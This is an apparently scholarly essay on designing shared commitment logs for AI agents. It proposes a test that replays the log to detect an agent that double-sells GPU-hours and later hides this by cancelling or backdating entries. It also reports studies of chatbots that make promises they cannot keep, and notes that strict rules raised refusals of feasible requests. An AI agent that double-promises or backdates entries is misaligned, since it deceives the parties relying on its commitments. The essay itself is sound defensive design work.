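# Distinguishing Legitimate Revision of Logged Commitments from Equivocation by AI Agents

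## Logged commitments and the two meanings of equivocation

AI agents are programs that plan and act on behalf of a person or an organisation. Most are now built around large language models. When agents of different organisations trade, they make promises, such as to supply computing time, hold a hotel room or finish a job by a certain date. A commitment log is a shared record of these promises. Agents can add entries to it, but nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for an Australian government department, warns of failures between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. It finds that the available controls shift towards shared frameworks and public infrastructure as agents deal across organisational boundaries.

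Plans change, so a usable log has to let an agent withdraw or replace a promise. But an agent that has promised the same thing to two parties can later use the same kind of entry to undo one of those promises.

Suppose an agent S has 100 GPU-hours to sell for Friday (a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the processors that run AI models). On Monday, S promises 80 hours to a buyer, P. On Tuesday, S promises 60 to another buyer, Q, so it now owes 140 hours but has only 100. On Wednesday, S adds an entry cancelling the promise to P. Anyone who checks only the outstanding promises on Thursday will see that S owes 60 of its 100 hours, and will find nothing wrong.

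Wednesday's entry proves that S had signed a withdrawal by Wednesday. It does not prove that S had any right to withdraw, and it does not change the fact that S took Q's order on Tuesday while P's still stood. If S had logged the same cancellation on Monday night, it could have kept its promise to Q. P might still have had a grievance, but over a broken promise rather than a double one. The entry could have the same wording in both cases and differ only in its position in the log.

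### Commitments and what can happen to them

Researchers on multi-agent systems, the study of how independent programs interact, have worked on promises of this sort for decades. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, recalls that older AI research used "commitment" to mean a single agent's attachment to a belief or a plan, and that a good planner kept as few of these as possible. Singh's "social" commitment is a relation between a debtor and the creditor to whom the debtor owes an act. It can exist regardless of what either party believes or intends. This suits a log well, because P and Q can agree on what S owes without agreeing on what, if anything, S meant.

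Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, a language for specifying commitments, use a notation with four places, here in the form C(debtor, creditor, condition, act). S's two promises are then:

- C(S, P, true, 80 GPU-hours on Friday)
- C(S, Q, true, 60 GPU-hours on Friday)

"True" in the third place means the promise has no condition. If S had wanted payment first, the condition might have been "P pays by Thursday". A commitment is *detached* when its condition comes true, and from then on the debtor owes the act outright. It is *discharged* when the debtor performs, which can happen before the condition comes true, as when a seller delivers before the buyer pays. It is *violated* if the condition has come true and the act will now never happen, and *expired* if the condition can no longer come true. The theory is still in use. *Azorus* (Chopra, Baldoni and colleagues, 2025) has agents work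 out these states from timestamped messages, and *GenCoord* (2026) applies the same four-place notation to agents built on language models.

Six operations matter for what follows. The division of powers between debtor and creditor is Singh's.

- Create: the debtor makes the promise, as S does to P on Monday.
- Discharge: the debtor performs the act, here by supplying the hours on Friday.
- Cancel: the debtor withdraws the promise, which is also known as revocation.
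- Release: the creditor lets the debtor off, as P might if its own project fell through.
- Delegate: the debtor hands the duty to a new debtor, perhaps another seller with idle processors.
- Assign: the creditor hands the benefit to a new creditor, so that S owes the 80 hours to somebody other than P.

Each state in this scheme describes a single commitment. Singh's test of compliance also treats commitments separately. An agent complies if no course of dealing ends with it owing an act whose condition came true and which it did not perform. S passes on Tuesday because it has not yet failed to do anything it owed. If P happens to release S on Thursday and S supplies Q on Friday, S also passes at the end of the week, and Tuesday's overlap does not appear in the history of either commitment. Singh's test also ignores the difference between cancelling a commitment and violating it. That is reasonable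 for checking whether the creditor got what the debtor promised, but it does not help distinguish an open withdrawal from a double sale.

### The machinery of the log

The techniques that make a log trustworthy come mostly from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, generalises the pattern. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it in 2026 as RFC 9943. The design is meant for software makers, who register signed statements about their products with a "transparency service", the operator of the log. A promise can also be a signed statement, and much of the design applies to logged promises.

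A digital signature is a value that S computes from an entry and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. The signature only ties the entry to a key. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, a design study of an airline's agent booking rooms for stranded passengers, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) stress that a valid signature does not show that the signer is authorised to bind its organisation, and that an exchange of messages does not show that anyone has reserved the rooms.

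A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, 64 hexadecimal characters long under the common SHA-256 method. No one knows how to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash. To build a Merkle tree, the operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Changing, deleting or reordering any entry changes the root. To show that an entry is in the tree, the operator provides the neighbouring hashes on the path from that entry to the root, three of them for a log of eight entries. This *inclusion proof* stays small as the log grows. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such logs to the actions of AI agents, cites a result of 3 kilobytes for 80 million events. A *consistency proof* also uses hashes from the tree, to show that a later tree contains an earlier one unchanged, with new entries only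 at the end.

When the operator registers an entry, it gives the submitter a receipt, a signed proof that the entry is in the log. The operator also periodically signs a checkpoint, which contains the tree's size, its root and the time. The IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft specification for logs about AI agents, describes a working system with a checkpoint every five minutes. In that system, the operator is supposed to sign a receipt as soon as it accepts an entry, so that if no later checkpoint covers the entry, the holder can publish the receipt as evidence of the omission.

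Witnesses guard against an operator who rewrites the log and signs the new version. A witness fetches the latest checkpoint, verifies the operator's signature and a consistency proof against the last checkpoint it saw, countersigns, and publishes the countersignature somewhere the operator cannot write. On its first visit, a witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare against, so its countersignature shows only that the operator signed this checkpoint and does not rule out an earlier rewrite.

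### Three times in one entry

An entry can carry three different times. For example, S might cancel on Wednesday, date the entry Monday, and declare the cancellation effective from Monday night.

| Entry | Effective period | Date its author states | Registration time |
|---|---|---|---|
| S promises P 80 hours | Monday to Friday | Monday | Monday |
| S promises Q 60 hours | Tuesday to Friday | Tuesday | Tuesday |
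| S cancels the promise to P | from Monday night | Monday | Wednesday |

The effective period is the span for which the author means the entry to apply. It is a term like any other, and an author can have good reasons to set it in the past or the future. The stated date is when the author says it wrote the entry. The registration time is when the log accepted the entry, and it is the only one of the three that S does not choose, provided that checkpoints and witnesses keep the operator honest about it. S never owed more than 80 hours at once according to the effective periods in the table, but it owed 140 from Tuesday to Wednesday according to the registration times.

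Two drafts for agent logs separate the time a record is registered from the time of the event it describes. In the IETF's *Agent Record* draft, the date-of-issue field always holds the registration time, and any date for a claim about the past goes in the text of the claim. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), a draft that adapts RFC 9943 to agents, has separate fields for when the agent completed an action, when the operator's software captured it and when the log admitted it. The log must refuse any record captured more than 300 seconds before submission. The completion time is also an input to the hash that links each record to the one before, which commits the agent's operator to the time it stated, whether or not that time is true.

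### A log that equivocates and an agent that equivocates

Birkholz and colleagues define equivocation as a fault of the log, in which a transparency service gives the parties who rely on it inconsistent proofs about which statement is at a given position. For example, the operator equivocates if it shows P a log whose second entry is the promise to Q, and shows Q a log whose second entry is something else. Non-equivocation means that every proof comes from a single data structure with one sequence of statements, so everyone with access sees the same entries in the same order.

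None of this restricts what an issuer, the party who signs a statement, may put into the sequence. RFC 9943 explicitly lets an issuer register amended statements about the same subject as its view changes, and it lets different issuers register conflicting statements. The service treats the content of a statement as opaque, and the issuer may encrypt it. RFC 9943 acknowledges that transparency makes issuers accountable for what they signed but does not prevent them from being dishonest.

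The service therefore accepts both parts of S's double sale. On Monday it verifies S's signature, applies its registration policy, logs the promise to P and returns a receipt. On Tuesday it does the same for the promise to Q. P and Q can each demand inclusion proofs for both entries, and the witnesses can countersign every checkpoint. Every check will succeed, because none of them adds the promised amounts, 80 and 60. The standard permits a service to inspect content and enforce rules for particular kinds of statement, so an operator could in principle refuse a promise that exceeded the seller's stock. But the operator would need a reliable figure for the stock, which the standard doesn't require.

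Equivocation by an agent is a different fault. An agent equivocates when it holds commitments in force at the same time even though, when it made the later one, no course of action open to it would have kept them all. S does this on Tuesday, even though the log may be flawless.

The two faults are separate, but a dishonest log operator can hide an agent's dishonesty or make an honest agent look dishonest. The operator can conceal a real double sale by hiding Q's entry from P and P's entry from Q. If S and P had instead agreed on Monday night to cancel their deal, and the operator left that entry out of the version it showed to Q, S would look to Q like a cheat. A fair accusation against an agent therefore requires a consistent log, though a consistent log is never enough to support one.

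Confidentiality can keep the parties from seeing the whole record just as effectively, with nobody at fault. In the airline case, Eberhardt and Habiba found that once three competing hotels may not see one another's terms, each hotel can see only its own exchange with the airline in the shared record, and only the airline can put the three deals together. In the GPU sale, the seller, S, is in the middle. If P and Q may each read only their own entries, only S can notice the overlap it created, and exposing S would take an auditor with access to both deals.

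### What the agent-log proposals of 2026 record

Proposals for logging the conduct of AI agents have multiplied during 2026, many of them as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that expire after six months and are not standards. Sahu (2026), in *Agent Action Receipts*, compares several and proposes another. Most of them record actions. The log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) holds the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool it called and a hash of the tool's arguments. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, adds the class of principal behind the action and the verdict on it. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, also covers messages between agents and human approvals, but warns that an anchored hash shows only that a record existed by a certain time, not that it is true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) guarantees the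 integrity of whatever reaches the recorder, but expressly does not guarantee that everything will reach it. Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, comes closer to recording promises. Both organisations sign for a requested action, so that settling a dispute need not depend on weighing one side's log against the other's.

Some of these logs could record a promise as an action. Emirdag's list of actions that an operator must record includes creating, amending or ending a legal obligation. But each agent identity has its own chain of records, with no defined order between records in different chains. If S's owner used one agent to deal with P and another to deal with Q, the two promises would be in separate chains, and the chains alone would not show which came first. The *Agent Record* draft, used by a community of more than 600 agents, covers identity,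 history, stored memory, signed claims, disputes and retractions, but has no entry type for a promise.

A few proposals deal with agreements directly. JACS's *Commitment Schema*, a document format for signed commitments between agents, gives each commitment a status such as active, completed, renegotiated, disputed or revoked, and links each new version to the one before. Morrison's *Identity Accord Protocol* (2026) specifies agreements that authorised officers of two organisations sign, though agents can help in the process. Each organisation's own log records when the parties execute or amend the agreement, when one of them revokes it, and when it expires. To check whether an agreement is in force, an outsider checks the signatures and the term and searches both parties' logs for a revocation. S's deals with P and Q would both pass that check on Tuesday. Morrison's revised draft of August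 still describes agreements between two parties. IETF's *AGTP-Commerce* (2026) and Stone's *ATXN* (2026) likewise set out how two agents commit to a transaction and which signed elements make it up.

*PACT* (Sharma, 2026), a draft contract protocol for agents, does name the problem. Researchers in automated contracting have long known of the eager bidder who takes on more work than it can do. Sharma's remedy is to have the seller stake a bond on each contract and lose it if a failure is proven. Bonds make overselling expensive, but they do not reveal it before the work is due, and a seller who expects one of two buyers to drop out may find the risk worth taking.

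Two research systems keep closer track of what an agent owes. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) gives an agent a ledger of its promises and of who has released it from them, but the agent writes the ledger for itself and no creditor sees it. *GenCoord* comes closest to testing compatibility. Before a commitment is formed, its software checks that the two agents' plans fit together, including the quantity of goods one will hand to the other. But it compares only the two sides of a single bargain, so S and Q, who agree on every detail of theirs, would pass.

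## Testing whether promises were incompatible when made

Someone can detect S's double sale only by comparing its two promises as they stood on Tuesday. The log's operator or an auditor can do this by running a short test each time an agent logs a new promise (entry n).

1. Replay the log from the first entry up to entry n, and ignore everything after it.
2. List the debtor's commitments in force at that position, including the new one. This is the set F.
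3. Establish what the debtor could do at that moment, given its stock, its tools and what others owed it.
4. Look for a course of action that would keep every promise in F. If there is none, flag entry n.
5. Keep the flag, whatever promises the debtor later makes, changes or withdraws.

For a seller of one divisible good, step 4 compares a sum with the seller's capacity. Let q be the amount due under each promise and K the amount the seller could supply when entry n was logged. The test flags entry n if the sum of q across the promises in F is greater than K. On Tuesday the sum was 80 + 60 = 140 GPU-hours, and K was 100.

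F depends only on entries 1 to n, so a revocation on Wednesday shortens Wednesday's list but doesn't change Tuesday's. New evidence about K, however, can show that the flag was a mistake. If S can show that it had 150 hours on Tuesday, the auditor can log a correction that refers to the flag.

### What was in force and what was possible

Existing tools can do most of step 2. Chopra and Singh's Cupid works out the state of each commitment with a database query over logged events. One of its rules restricts any query to events before a chosen instant, which amounts to replaying the log up to that instant. A designer would have to add events for revocation, release and supersession, which are not built into Cupid, and timestamp every event with its registration time. If the timestamp were the date the author stated, S could backdate Wednesday's cancellation to Monday, and the query for Tuesday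 would leave out the promise to P.

Software can also update the list as commitments change. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives each delegated task a record with a version number and a life-cycle state, and keeps a graph of the live commitments and which ones support others. This helps agents that need to know their current commitments. An auditor who needs the list for an earlier date will still have to rebuild it from the log, unless someone saved the graph from that date.

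Step 4 has to cover the whole of F, because checking promises two at a time can miss a conflict. If S has 100 hours and promises 40 to each of three buyers, it can keep any two of the promises but not all three. The check also has to account for delivery dates. If Q will take its hours on either Friday or Saturday, and S has 100 on each day, S can keep both of its promises. The check should exclude commitments that don't compete with the new one for anything. Otherwise, it would flag an agent that was already short of GPU-hours for promising somebody a written report.

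*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a working check for a single promise, which is step 4 with one promise in F. The paper studies chatbots that promise things they have no means of doing. For example, a chatbot without a scheduler says it will remind the user tomorrow, but it will not run again until the user writes. Such a promise can be recognized as empty when it is made. The paper defines a promise as feasible if some path of execution would carry out the act in time, given the agent's tools and its ability to run later, to remember and to hand work to people.

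Their checker first picks out promises without seeing which tools the agent has, then applies fixed rules that compare each promise with the agent's configuration. On 293 requests for a later action, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters made an impossible promise in 37.2% of replies when they had no tools and no information about their limits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which also served as the judge in the study, did so in 4.4%. The rules' feasibility verdicts matched those of human annotators for 83% of the promises that both the checker and the annotators had picked out. But the researchers had set up the agents themselves, so they knew exactly what each could do. S's promise to Q would also pass a check of this kind, since S could easily supply 60 hours if it owed nothing else.

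An agent's means include what other agents owe it. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (Marengo, Baldoni and Baroglio, 2011) defines *control* as an agent's power to bring something about, either through its own actions or through commitments owed to it. The paper calls a commitment *safe* if the debtor has enough control to guarantee that it can perform. Suppose another seller, T, has promised S 50 hours for Friday. With its own 100 hours and T's 50, S can cover 140, so the test doesn't flag the promise to Q. If T backs out on Thursday, S will have to disappoint a buyer, but it did nothing wrong on Tuesday.

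### Five versions of the GPU sale

In each version below, S makes its promise to P on Monday and its promise to Q on Tuesday. The figures are from the moment S makes its promise to Q.

| What happens to the promise to P, or to S's stock | Commitments in F | Hours owed | Hours available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The promise to P still stands | P 80, Q 60 | 140 | 100 | Flag |
| The promise to P ended on Monday night | Q 60 | 60 | 100 | No flag |
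| S revokes the promise to P on Wednesday | P 80, Q 60 | 140 | 100 | Flag |
| S and P agree on Monday night to cut 80 hours to 40 | P 40, Q 60 | 100 | 100 | No flag |
| S has 200 hours until Wednesday, then loses half | P 80, Q 60 | 140 | 200 | No flag |

The test gives the same result whether S revokes on Wednesday or never revokes, because the two logs are identical up to Tuesday's entry. When S loses half its machines, it owes 140 hours but can supply only 100, the same figures as in the double sale, so one buyer will go short. But S could have supplied both buyers when it made the promises, and a test that used Thursday's stock would treat the breakdown as an oversale. The test would still flag any new order S took on Thursday, even one for ten hours.

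A flag marks equivocation if the capacity figure is right. Whether a withdrawal or a change of terms is a permitted revision or an open breach depends on whether the debtor had the right to make it. In the case where the promise to P ended on Monday night, the revision was permitted if P released S or the terms let S withdraw. If S withdrew without that right, it committed an open breach and P may have a claim against it, but S was then free to deal with Q. The agreed cut to 40 hours is a permitted revision. If S logs a withdrawal from one of the two deals after losing its machines, that is an open breach unless the terms excuse it. If S says nothing and fails to deliver on Friday, that is ordinary non-performance, which Singh's test of compliance already catches.

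These labels apply to entries rather than to agents, so one agent's entries can receive several different labels in a week. If P releases S from its promise on Wednesday because P's project has fallen through, the release is a permitted revision, but S's Tuesday promise to Q remains an equivocation. This is because P and Q spent a day counting on hours that S could give to only one of them, and either might have turned down another supplier in that time. The outcome also depends on exactly when a revocation takes effect, which the log's rules must specify.

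### Two time axes

Designers of databases that keep a history have separate names for the times involved here. Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues (1998), in *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts*, define the *valid time* of a fact as the time when it is true in the reality the database describes. Users usually supply it. The *transaction time* is the time during which the fact is current in the database, from when it is entered until it is logically deleted. The system supplies this time, which cannot extend into the future, and nobody can change the part that is already past. A table with one time of each kind is *bitemporal*.

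In a commitment log, the effective period is a valid time, and the registration time is the start of a transaction time. An append-only log never erases an old entry, but a later entry can make it no longer current. S's cancellation on Wednesday shows why the log needs both times. The table shows the hours S owes for Friday, depending on which version of the log one reads and which day's commitments one looks up.

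| Version of the log | Under promises in effect on Tuesday | Under promises in effect on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| As it stood on Tuesday | 140 | 140 |
| As it stood on Thursday, if the cancellation applies from Wednesday | 140 | 60 |
| As it stood on Thursday, if the cancellation applies from Monday night | 60 | 60 |

The overlap no longer appears in the last row, and it would also be missing from a log that kept only effective periods. The log as it stood on Tuesday shows 140 whichever date S chose, because it did not yet contain Wednesday's entry.

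Transaction time alone is not enough either, because it does not show when the promised hours are needed. Suppose P wants its 80 hours on Friday and Q wants its 60 on Saturday. Both promises are in the log on Tuesday, but they do not compete, because S has 100 hours on each day. The test therefore uses transaction time in step 2 to decide which promises count, and valid time in step 4 to decide whether they compete.

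An honest agent can also log things late. Suppose P released S by telephone on Monday night, but S didn't log the release until Wednesday. The test would flag the promise to Q because the log showed 140 hours on Tuesday. P's signature on the release would support S's account, and an auditor could attach it to the flag as an explanation. The flag should still stay in the record, because on Tuesday Q had no way of knowing about the phone call.

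### The parallel with promissory fraud

Lawyers also distinguish a promise that was false when made from one that the promisor broke later. Ayres and Klass (2004) explain in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach* that breaking a promise is not, strictly speaking, a lie, since a promise concerns a future act and a lie misrepresents an existing fact. But most promises also convey that the promisor intends to perform, and an intention is an existing fact. Someone who makes a promise without that intention commits promissory fraud, and a court can award punitive damages on top of compensation. Someone who intended to perform but later changed their mind has only broken a contract.

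*New Rules for Promissory Fraud* (Ayres and Klass, 2006) presents the proposals of their book *Insincere Promises* as draft rules. A promise conveys something about the promisor's intention that is true or false when the promise is made, regardless of later performance. Non-performance is evidence of that original intention, but it is never conclusive. The draft lists other evidence, including a short interval between promise and failure, a lack of any preparation, a history of similar broken promises, and proof that the promisor knew, when promising, that it would be unable to perform. A record that S sold 60 hours on Tuesday, when 80 of its 100 were already promised, would help prove such knowledge.

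*The promise is the lie*, a Daily Journal guide for litigators, describes *Lazar v. Superior Court*, a 1996 California case. An employer assured a prospective employee of a secure job and significant pay rises. According to the complaint, it was already planning a merger that would eliminate the job, and its policy limited annual rises to 2% or 3%. The court held that these allegations were enough for a claim of promissory fraud. The guide advises litigators to look for facts of this kind from the time of the promise, and not to rely on the failure to perform. Replaying the log up to Tuesday's entry provides such facts for S.

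A promisor can commit fraud without breaking a promise. In an example from Ayres and Klass, Leona takes an option on Donald's land. She has a year to buy it at $100,000, and owes Donald $5,000 if she doesn't. She secretly doesn't intend to buy, and only wants to keep the land from a competitor. At the end of the year she pays the $5,000, as agreed, but she has still misled Donald, who would have charged more had he known. A civil claim requires a loss, so in practice it usually requires non-performance as well. The criminal offence of false promise does not, and in *United States v. Mucci* (1980) a federal appeals court held that not having breached yet was no defence. Similarly, promises can be flagged as incompatible even if no buyer goes without what they were promised.

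The parallel fails because promissory fraud concerns sincerity, whereas the log tests only feasibility, and a promise can meet one standard and fail the other. S might have two sales agents that share a stock figure neither has updated. Both promise in good faith, but the test flags the second sale. Or S might have 200 hours and promise 140 of them while planning to sell all 200 to a higher bidder on Thursday. That is promissory fraud, but the test does not flag it because the promises fit within S's stock.

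Ayres and Klass criticise courts for assuming that anyone who misrepresents an intention must do so knowingly. They note that an agent can be mistaken about what its principal intends, and that a promisor can honestly misjudge the chance of performing. They propose liability in such cases for *nonfraudulent* promissory misrepresentation, which courts had not recognised at the time. A flag matches this kind of misrepresentation more closely than it matches fraud, because the former requires a false representation but no knowledge that it was false. Further evidence is needed to determine whether a series of flags points to dishonesty.

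The log's standard is also much lower than the one they propose for promises, under which courts would presume that a promise conveys at least an even chance of performance. A seller with a one-in-five chance of getting its machines by Friday would fail that standard but pass the log's test, because some course of events would still let it deliver.

### When capacity is private or uncertain

S may be the only party with access to the number of GPU-hours it has. This is the most serious difficulty for the test, because every flag in the GPU example depends on the figure of 100 GPU-hours.

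Some promises can be shown to be incompatible without a capacity figure. Examples are promising room 412 to two different guests for Friday night, or granting two exclusive licences to the same software. For divisible goods, the log's rules could require sellers to state their capacity in a signed entry before they sell. S has little reason to understate its capacity, since that would limit its sales. It could overstate its capacity to avoid being flagged, but it would then have signed a false figure that a meter reading or a supplier's invoice might later disprove. If S won't state a capacity, the right result is "undetermined". Q can still see from the log that S had 140 hours outstanding on Tuesday, and compare that with whatever it knows about S.

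When a seller's capacity is uncertain, the test should use a range. Suppose S expects to have between 90 and 150 hours on Friday, depending on repairs. A fair rule would flag S only if its promises totaled more than 150 hours, because up to that point S might still keep them all. In Marengo and colleagues' terms, the promises would be safe only if they totaled no more than 90 hours. S has promised 140 hours, so the log can list the promises as possible but not assured, and Q can decide whether to look for a second supplier. A rule that flagged all unsafe promises would protect Q better, but it would also flag sellers for risks that many buyers accept for a lower price.

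Reservations make it possible to test whether promises clash without disclosing the seller's total stock. Tang and colleagues distinguish a promise that an agent could keep from one that it has *anchored* by calling the tool that puts it into effect, such as one that sets a reminder. The small models they tested, when given a scheduler, left 7.6% of the promises that needed such a call unanchored, excluding replies that were really questions to the user. A seller of computing time could anchor each sale by reserving the hours on its cluster and logging the cluster's signed confirmation. If the cluster never reserves the same hours twice, S could not have obtained a confirmation for all of Q's 60 hours on Tuesday, and Q would have noticed the missing confirmation.

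The confirmation would have to identify the sale it belonged to. Tang and colleagues check only that the agent called a suitable tool, not that the details of the call match the promise. Under that check, S could attach the reservation it had made for P to its promise to Q. The scheme also relies on the cluster's software being outside S's control, or at least open to audit.

### Promises with conditions

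Overlapping promises don't always mislead the buyer. Suppose S had told Q on Tuesday that the hours were subject to availability. In the four-place notation, the promise would be C(S, Q, at least 60 hours remain after earlier orders, 60 GPU-hours on Friday). S could keep this promise and the one to P by supplying P first, then supplying Q only if at least 60 hours remain. The test correctly doesn't flag this promise, because Q knew when buying that earlier orders would be filled first.

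The qualification has to be in the entry that Q receives. Ayres and Klass would let promisors disclaim any representation that they intend to perform, either expressly or through trade custom, but an undisclosed condition can still make a promise misleading, to a degree that depends on the condition. They are more tolerant of a promisor who privately intends to perform unless costs rise than of one who intends to perform unless a better offer comes along. As an example of custom, they note that a law school applicant who pays a deposit to a fallback school while waiting to hear from a first choice deceives nobody, because such a deposit does not convey a present intention to enrol.

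S could permanently avoid flags by making every sale subject to availability, but buyers could see from the log that none of its promises was firm, and could pay less. The condition must also be defined in terms that can be checked against the log, because S promises Q very little if S can decide what counts as available. For example, "after earlier orders" is clear if it means orders registered before this one.

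A harder case arises when both promises are conditional and the two conditions may never both come true. S might promise P 80 hours if P pays by Wednesday, and promise Q 60 hours if Q wins a certain contract. Such promises are compatible if the conditions exclude each other, as when one promise applies if the market price is above $2 an hour and the other if it is $2 or less. They are also compatible if S controls one of the conditions, because S can keep both promises by preventing that condition from coming true. But S controls neither P's payment nor Q's contract, and both could happen, in which case S will have to break a promise.

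It is better to mark the promise to Q as a conditional clash when S makes it, and to add a further note if both conditions are met. Flagging S as if it already owed 140 hours would be too harsh, since it may never owe more than 80. Waiting until both conditions are met would date the fault too late, because S chose on Tuesday to run the risk. In Mel Brooks's film *The Producers*, an example Ayres and Klass use, a producer sells more than 1,000% of the interest in a musical. The shares conflict only if the show makes a profit, and the producer is counting on a flop. His promises would pass a test that required only one possible outcome in which nobody could complain.

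### Refusing an entry or flagging it

A log operator can refuse a promise that fails the test, or accept it and attach the flag. In RFC 9943, Birkholz and colleagues allow for refusal through a *registration policy*, a precondition that the service enforces before it registers a statement. The service checks this policy against the entry's readable header and other metadata, so S and Q would have to put the resource, the amount and the date where the operator can read them. An auditor who later gets access to encrypted entries can run the test on them, but too late to refuse them.

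If the log rejects Tuesday's promise, it protects Q immediately. If S still prefers Q's business, it must first log a withdrawal from its deal with P. S then breaches that deal openly instead of equivocating, and P can see the breach and act on it.

Refusal has drawbacks, though. S can still send Q a signed promise directly, and then only Q will have a record of the double sale. Even if S gives up, the log won't show that it tried to sell the same hours twice unless the operator also records refused entries. An error in the capacity figure can block an honest sale. And if the promises to P and Q arrive at nearly the same moment, the operator will refuse whichever it placed second, so the buyers need proof of which arrived first.

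Marengo and colleagues object in principle to building rules into preconditions, because agents then have no choice but to obey, and they define a norm as something an agent can break and answer for. They also note that rules hidden in the definitions of actions are hard to find and revise. The practical part of their objection also applies to commitment logs. A seller may have a good reason to promise more than it can deliver, such as when a hospital needs computing time immediately and there is no time to renegotiate with anyone. A log that flags the conflict instead of blocking the promise would let the seller make it and explain why afterwards.

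Experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest that strictness can make models refuse more feasible requests. One remedy they tested was an instruction never to promise a later action without calling the right tool, and to say so plainly if no tool would do. Where the models had a scheduler, this cut failures by only 4.4 percentage points and raised the share of feasible requests they refused by 8.8 points. Running the checker on each reply and having the model rewrite the ones it flagged cut failures by 12.5 points and raised refusals by just 0.8. However, on a sample weighted towards suspect replies, human annotators disagreed with 31% of the checker's findings of failure. With an error rate like that, an operator that refused entries would block many sound promises, whereas if it only flagged them, mistaken flags could be contested. A test that adds up quantities from structured entries would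 avoid these mistakes about language, but it could still use the wrong stock figure.

Flagging a conflict helps little if nobody reads the flag in time, so the operator should send the result to Q with the receipt for the entry. It should also tell P, since either buyer may receive less than promised. The operator can tell them only that S's outstanding promises for Friday exceed its stated capacity, without naming the other buyer or giving the amounts. This still reveals something about S's business, and S would have to accept that as a condition of using the log.

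An operator can also use both methods. If the entries alone clearly show a clash, such as the same room promised twice for the same night, it can refuse the second promise and record the attempt. If the clash depends on a capacity figure that might be wrong or out of date, it is better to accept the promise and flag it.

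## Expiry dates and conditions fixed in advance

When S cancelled its promise to P on Wednesday, anyone judging the cancellation had to ask whether S had the right to withdraw and when the withdrawal took effect. Neither question arises if Monday's entry gives the promise an end date. P sees the date before relying on the promise, and the promise ends then without further action by S. An auditor needs only the original entry and the time to tell whether the promise has ended. S set the date before Q's order arrived, so it can't choose one to suit itself afterwards. This makes expiry the least disputable way for a promise to end, provided that the date was in the entry P accepted. If S adds a date later, it is changing the terms and needs P's agreement.

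### Three meanings of "expired"

An offer expires if the other party doesn't accept it in time. Suppose S offers P 80 GPU-hours for Friday and keeps the offer open until noon on Tuesday. If P doesn't accept it by then, S never owes P any hours.

People also say that a duty has expired when the time for performing it has run out. If S owes P 80 hours on Friday, that time runs out at midnight. By then S has either kept the promise or broken it, and P can't tell which from the word "expired".

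In the commitment theory introduced earlier, a commitment counts as expired only if its condition can no longer come true. Chopra and Singh give the example of a merchant who quotes a price and promises to ship within five days of payment if the customer pays at least 90% of the price within ten days of the quote. If ten days pass without payment, the commitment expires. If the customer pays on day eight and the merchant has shipped nothing by day 13, the merchant has violated the commitment. An offer that nobody accepts also counts as expired, because its condition is acceptance.

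In another example from Chopra and Singh, the merchant owes the customer a 110% refund if it violates the commitment, but no refund if the commitment expires. A merchant that could log its missed delivery as "expired" would avoid paying the refund. A log should therefore use "expired" only where the debtor owed nothing when the time ran out.

### A minute either side of noon

In the four-place notation, S's offer is C(S, P, P accepts before noon on Tuesday, 80 GPU-hours on Friday). The offer is in force from Monday because P can turn it into a firm duty until noon on Tuesday. It therefore belongs in the list F if S makes Q a firm promise of 60 hours in the meantime.

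| S's promise to Q registered at | P's reply | Hours S owes after noon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:59 | Accepts 30 seconds later | 140 | Conditional clash, then a note that both promises are due |
| 11:59 | None before noon | 60 | Conditional clash only |
| 12:01 | None before noon | 60 | No flag |
| 12:01 | Accepted at 11:58 | 140 | Flag |

In the second row, nobody loses anything, but the mark stays in the record. In the last row, the deadline doesn't help S, because P's acceptance had already made the 80 hours due on Friday.

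At 11:59, S could already promise Q the 60 hours on condition that P has not accepted by noon. The conditions on the two promises cannot both be met, so the promises do not clash under the test, and Q will know a minute later whether it gets the hours.

The log's rules must specify which time counts for P's acceptance. If P sends it at 11:58 and the log registers it at 12:01, it is late by registration time. Using registration time disadvantages P, but if the sending time counted, S could not be sure at 12:01 that the offer had lapsed, because an acceptance dated earlier might still arrive.

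### Intervals and their endpoints

The rules must also cover an acceptance registered at exactly noon. Mallya, Yolum and Singh, in *Resolving Commitments Among Autonomous Agents*, include both endpoints in an interval, while Chopra and Singh include the start but exclude the end. If an offer runs "from Monday to noon on Tuesday", an acceptance at exactly noon on Tuesday would bind S under the first convention but not the second.

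Issuers of web certificates face the same problem. The CA/Browser Forum (2026), a body of certificate issuers and browser makers, counts both the first and last moments of a certificate's validity, and counts any fraction of a second beyond a whole number of days as another day. A certificate that runs from midnight to midnight 200 days later is therefore one second too long for a 200-day limit. The Forum advises issuers not to use the maximum by default, and DigiCert, a large issuer, stops at 199 days.

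A time limit can mean that something must happen at least once during a period, or that it must hold throughout. S could promise P 80 GPU-hours at some point on Friday, or ten GPUs throughout an eight-hour working day. Both total 80 GPU-hours, but Mallya and colleagues show that the two kinds of promise differ in how soon anyone can know the outcome.

| The promised state must hold | Earliest moment P can know S kept the promise | Earliest moment P can know S broke it |
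|---|---|---|
| At some instant in the period | Start of the period | End of the period |
| At every instant in the period | End of the period | Start of the period |

A new commitment is neither satisfied nor breached, but it can later become one or the other, and then it stays that way. Mallya and colleagues also rule out any operation on a breached commitment, so if S failed to supply the hours on Friday, it could not log a cancellation for them on Saturday.

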